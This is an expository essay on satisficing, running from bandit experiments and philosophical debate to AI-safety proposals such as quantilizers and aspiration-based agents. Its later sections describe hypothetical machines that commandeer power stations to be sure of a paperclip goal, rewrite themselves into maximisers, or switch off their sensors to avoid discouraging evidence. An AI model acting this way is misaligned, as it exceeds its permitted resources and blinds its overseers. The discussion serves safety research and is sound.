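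With a target of 1, both scores are negative, at −0.3 and −0.12. The agent plays the second machine, but as that machine's share of trials grows, its score falls until the first machine has the higher score. In the long run the agent keeps the two scores about equal, which means playing the worse machine 37.5% of the time. Compared with always playing the better machine, it loses 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075 per trial, or 75 per thousand trials, for as long as it keeps playing.

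A low target can also reduce an agent's reward. With a target of 0.4, an agent that has tried the first machine 90 times and the second 10 times gives them scores of 0.09 and 0.03. It therefore stays with the first machine, which meets the target but yields 0.2 less per trial, on average, than the second.

Shinriki and colleagues' main experiment used eight machines, with probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. They measured *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always playing the best machine. The agent had less regret than SAT-UCB⁺, a rival satisficing method, when the target lay midway between the probabilities of the two best machines, so that only the best could meet it. When the target was 1.0, the agent's regret grew linearly.

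They also tested a version that lowers an excessive target as evidence comes in. If the best machine so far has averaged 0.7 and its only rival 0.5, their formula reduces a target of 1 to about 0.84 after ten trials of the rival, 0.74 after twenty and 0.70 after fifty. This version had less regret than both the fixed target of 1.0 and SAT-UCB⁺. The result supports Simon's suggestion about falling standards, but only in one simple kind of task. A proof that regret stays finite covers only fixed targets between the averages of the two best machines, so it doesn't apply to the adjusted version.

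A second experiment helps explain why the agent never settles. The agent's scores are equivalent to estimating each machine's pay-off by a weighted average of the target and the machine's record, where the weight on the record is the machine's share of trials. One machine paid 1 with probability 0.2, the other paid 1 with probability 0.8, and the target was 0.6. The agent had to alternate between them for 100 trials, after which it abandoned the worse one. By the formula, if that machine had paid exactly 0.2 on average, its estimate would be 0.4 after 100 trials and 0.58 after 1,000, when it would have had only 5% of the trials. The estimate for a neglected option therefore drifts towards the target. When the target is 1, neglected options come to look better than anything the agent can get.

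### Saving effort and refusing something better

Stopping a search early is easy to defend. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, compares two people in a cafeteria. One takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, and the other walks to the end of the line and takes the best. A more careful maximiser stops when further search isn't worth the effort. To judge this, she needs to know the chance of finding something better, how much better it might be, and how much effort looking would take. For a tube of toothpaste, gathering this information may not be worth the effort.

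Schmidtz explains such cases by distinguishing one part of a life from the whole. A person who wants her whole life to go as well as possible shouldn't spend months looking for the best house, because she has other things to do. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that when he was looking for a house, he listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85% of them, and he bought it and stayed.

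A sensible procedure can still produce an act that looks irrational. A shopper who always buys the same toothpaste may walk past a better and cheaper one with the price in plain view. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses such cases and proposes that we assess the deliberation and the action separately. The shopper's habit may be rational because comparing brands every week would waste her time, even if today's purchase is a mistake.

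Michael Slote defends a stronger view. Schmidtz quotes Slote's version of the house seller, who accepts a good offer at once although he would lose nothing and risk nothing by waiting a few days. He accepts because he is moderate in what he wants, not because he is anxious about the sale or dislikes haggling.

Schmidtz suspects that we approve of this seller because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, so we can't assume that our approval would survive if we stipulated that there was no risk. He removes the search by supposing that two offers arrive together, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000, and that the seller prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. Schmidtz thinks it is irrational to knowingly take the worse option in such a case.

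Tucker argues in *How to Think About Satisficing* that most supposed defences of satisficing actually defend something else. People can have a separate reason to take less than the best, such as a tie to their family, a duty not to violate someone's rights, a competing good that they can't weigh against the first, or the lack of any best option. Tucker calls this *motivated submaximization* and reserves "satisficing" for an agent who aims at a good enough amount purely for its own sake. He places Slote closer to motivated submaximization, because Slote's moderate person has a standing reason to take the best but treats the fact that he doesn't need more as a reason against it.

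Tucker then defends satisficing in his strict sense against three objections. The most common has two premises:

1. If one option is better than another, we have some reason to choose it.
2. If we have a reason to choose one option over another, we may take the other only if something counts against that reason.

Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. A reason can *require* a choice, so that ignoring it is wrong unless something outweighs it. It can also merely *justify* a choice, making it reasonable without making the alternative unreasonable. He suggests that defenders of satisficing say improvements are required until an option is good enough, and only justified after that. The seller may then take either offer. Tucker argues that critics have given no argument against reasons that merely justify, and that assuming such reasons don't exist amounts to assuming that satisficing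 is wrong.

The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that the satisficer has no reason at all to turn down the better option. Tucker answers that the $200,000 is itself a reason to accept the smaller offer, and a reason to accept one offer is a reason to decline the others. (The larger offer also contains $200,000, so the same reason supports both.)

Tucker's proposal has an awkward consequence. If $200,000 is the lowest offer that is good enough, the seller must prefer it to $199,999 but may also prefer it to a million dollars. Tucker claims only that the debate is at a stalemate, because the objections to satisficing fail but nobody has given a good positive argument for it.

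The third objection is that a satisficer frustrates his own goal. Tucker replies that this depends on the goal. Taking $200,000 frustrates the goal of a man who wants as much as he can get, but not that of a man whose ultimate aim is to get at least $200,000.

### Satisficing as maximising

An agent with that aim can be a utility maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to every acceptable outcome and 0 to every other, as with the client who would accept any finished house. For Simon's seller, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then tie for best, and he can pick either.

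Such a seller therefore refuses something better only if we rank the offers by money, which puts $25,000 first, because he is indifferent between the two. Schmidtz's seller, by contrast, prefers the larger offer, so no utility function that represents his preferences can have its maximum at $200,000. If he takes that offer anyway, he isn't maximising his utility.

The threshold function leaves out part of the search rule. When no offer reaches $15,000, every offer has a utility of 0, so they all tie for best, and a seller with this function would be indifferent between $5,000 and $14,000. Simon's seller would keep looking or lower his price.

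### Thresholds and risk

Under uncertainty, the expected value of the threshold function is the probability of an acceptable outcome, so an agent who maximises it will try to raise that probability even when it is already high. Suppose one buyer offers $25,000 and has a 99% chance of completing the purchase, while another offers $15,000 and has a 99.9% chance. Both prices are acceptable to the seller. If a failed sale brings nothing, the average receipts are $24,750 and $14,985. A seller with threshold utility takes the second offer, giving up almost $10,000 on average to raise the chance of a sale by 0.9 percentage points.

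When he can't be sure of reaching the threshold, he gambles. He prefers a 1% chance of $15,000, with nothing otherwise, to $14,900 for certain. Shinriki and colleagues cite studies showing a similar pattern in foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable sources of food when their expected intake is below what they need, and reliable ones when it is above. If a bird needs 10 units to survive the night, it will starve on a sure 9, but a coin toss between 6 and 12 gives it an even chance of surviving. If it needs only 8, it should take the sure 9.

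A satisficer can also apply a standard to the gamble itself. In Simon's 1953 draft, there are three ways to do this. The seller may require that every possible outcome be acceptable, that the average be acceptable, or that the chance of falling short stay below some limit. With a price of $15,000 and a limit of 5%, the rules can disagree:

| Plan | Every outcome at least $15,000? | Average at least $15,000? | Chance of falling short at most 5%? |
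|---|---|---|---|
| $15,500 for certain | yes | yes | yes |
| 60% chance of $30,000, otherwise nothing | no | yes ($18,000) | no |
| 96% chance of $15,000, otherwise $5,000 | no | no ($14,600) | yes |

An agent that maximises its chance of reaching the threshold must take the first plan. An agent following the third rule may take the first or the last.

### A machine that wants a million paperclips

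The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that satisficing isn't enough to make powerful AI systems safe. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible might turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Bostrom argues that a goal of only a million wouldn't remove the danger, because after making them the machine would still assign some small probability to having miscounted or made some of them badly. If its only aim is to be sure of reaching its goal, it can always use more resources to check.

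Suppose it has three plans:

| Plan | Chance of at least a million paperclips | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory once | 99% | nothing |
| Run it, count the paperclips and replace bad ones | 99.9% | the factory stays open another hour |
| Do the same for years, with every computer and power station in reach | 99.9999% | everyone else loses their electricity |

If the machine's utility is 1 for reaching a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, it chooses the third plan. Its utility has an upper limit and doesn't increase with paperclips beyond a million, but neither fact leads it to choose a modest plan. Its designers could subtract the cost of electricity from its utility, but they would then have to think of every other cost too.

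The machine could instead accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. All three plans then pass. The machine may take the first plan, but the rule doesn't favour it over the third. Bostrom notes that the first acceptable plan a machine thinks of might not be one a person would find natural.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, makes a similar point about machines that can build or modify other machines. Suppose a machine will accept any plan with an expected output of at least nine paperclips. It could run a process that makes ten with probability 0.9. It could also turn itself into a machine that makes as many as possible, which would easily exceed the threshold. Armstrong concludes that satisficers tend to become maximisers. His conclusion is too strong for a machine that already has an acceptable plan, because it gains nothing by changing. But its rule also allows the change,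 and if its ordinary plans fall short, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to meet the threshold.

Requiring the machine to keep its expected output above nine at all times could backfire. Once its expectation was above nine, the machine could switch off its sensors so that no new evidence would lower it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit a maximiser, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She imagines a system built to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that leaves out the harm of causing a crash. If causing a crash is profitable, a maximiser will find that strategy.

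A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a human trader would take it. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. If there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks each of the best 100 with probability 0.01 instead of 0.001, and never picks the other 900.

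Suppose these actions have utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and the action with utility 1,000 also causes a crash. The crash does 1,000,000 units of harm that the utility function doesn't count, and the other actions do none.

| q | Actions kept | Probability of each | Expected utility | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base distribution) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 950.5 | 10,000 |
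| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 995.5 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 (a maximiser) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With q = 0.1, the agent gets most of the available utility at a hundredth of the maximiser's expected harm.

### The bound on harm

In the table, expected harm is always 1/q times that of the base distribution. According to MIRI, this is the worst case, so a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

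1. The quantilizer either drops an action or multiplies its probability by at most 1/q.
2. No action does negative harm. So each action's contribution to expected harm, which is its probability times its harm, also grows by a factor of at most 1/q.
3. Adding up the contributions, total expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q.

The proof doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful, but it does need the assumption in the second step. If one action did 1,000,000 units of harm and another prevented as much, the base distribution's expected harm would be 0, and a quantilizer that kept the harmful action but not the other could still have an expected harm of 10,000.

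Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best possible policy in a certain sense. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* explains that if all we know about the harm is a limit on what the base policy does on average, no other policy gets more reward for the same worst-case expected harm. Suppose a policy makes some action more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base policy. All the harm might come from that action, and expected harm would then also grow by a factor of more than 10. So a policy that guarantees at most a tenfold increase in expected harm can't multiply any action's probability by more than 10. The way to get the most utility within that limit is to raise the probability of the best action tenfold, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does.

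A quantilizer is still a maximiser, but it chooses only among lotteries over actions that don't raise any action's probability too far above its baseline. If all lotteries were allowed, its choice would not be best, because taking the top action for certain has a higher expected utility.

The same commenter compares quantilizing with a common way of training language models from human feedback, which penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one. The penalty also keeps behaviour close to a base distribution, but it doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose the original model takes a disastrous action with probability one in a trillion, and the trained model takes it with probability 1% but otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is only about 0.32 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer. But the disaster has become ten billion times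 as likely, while a 0.1-quantilizer could make it at most ten times as likely.

### What the bound depends on

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the base distribution. If human traders cause a crash once in a million trades, a 0.1-quantilizer that imitates them causes one at most once in 100,000. If the base distribution is a random choice among all possible computer programs, nobody knows how much harm it does on average, so a limit of ten times that harm gives no assurance of safety. The base distribution must also contain good actions. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to have a good chance of finding such a plan, and the bound then allows a million times the base distribution's expected harm.

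Armstrong's worry about maximisers can be quantified here. If people would build a dangerous maximiser with probability p, the quantilizer builds one with probability at most p/q.

Repeated choices weaken the bound, as MIRI acknowledges. If each choice does separate harm, total harm still grows by a factor of at most 1/q. But if a disaster needs ten particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise each probability to 0.01, making the sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in which each action affects the next state. It shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximising.

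The LessWrong forum's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build. The main obstacle is finding a base distribution that is both safe and useful. People may have no safe examples to offer for the tasks that make a powerful AI system attractive.

### Aiming at an amount

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that try to hit a target exactly in expectation. They call the target an *aspiration*. Suppose a machine should make 100 paperclips on average, and it has one action that makes 60 and another that makes 160. It can take the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, because 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 160 = 100. There are usually many ways to hit the target, so the designers can make the agent prefer actions with fewer side effects.

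Over several steps, the agent adjusts its target at each step. Suppose its first action is equally likely to lead to a good supply of wire, from which it could make 0 to 300 paperclips, or a poor supply, from which it could make 0 to 100. On average the range is 0 to 200, and the target of 100 is halfway along it. The agent therefore aims for the halfway point in each case, which is 150 with the good supply and 50 with the poor one, so the average is still 100. An agent that maximised its chance of making at least 100 would do everything it could in the poor case to make all 100.

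Unlike the seller with threshold utility, an agent that ranks lotteries by how close their average number of paperclips is to 100 is not an expected utility maximiser. It finds 50 paperclips for certain as good as 150 for certain, since each is 50 away from the target. Under the independence condition, a coin toss between them would be no better than either. But the coin toss averages 100, so the agent strictly prefers it. The lotteries can still be ranked by a single number, minus the distance between the average and 100, but that number isn't the expected value of any utility function on the number of paperclips.
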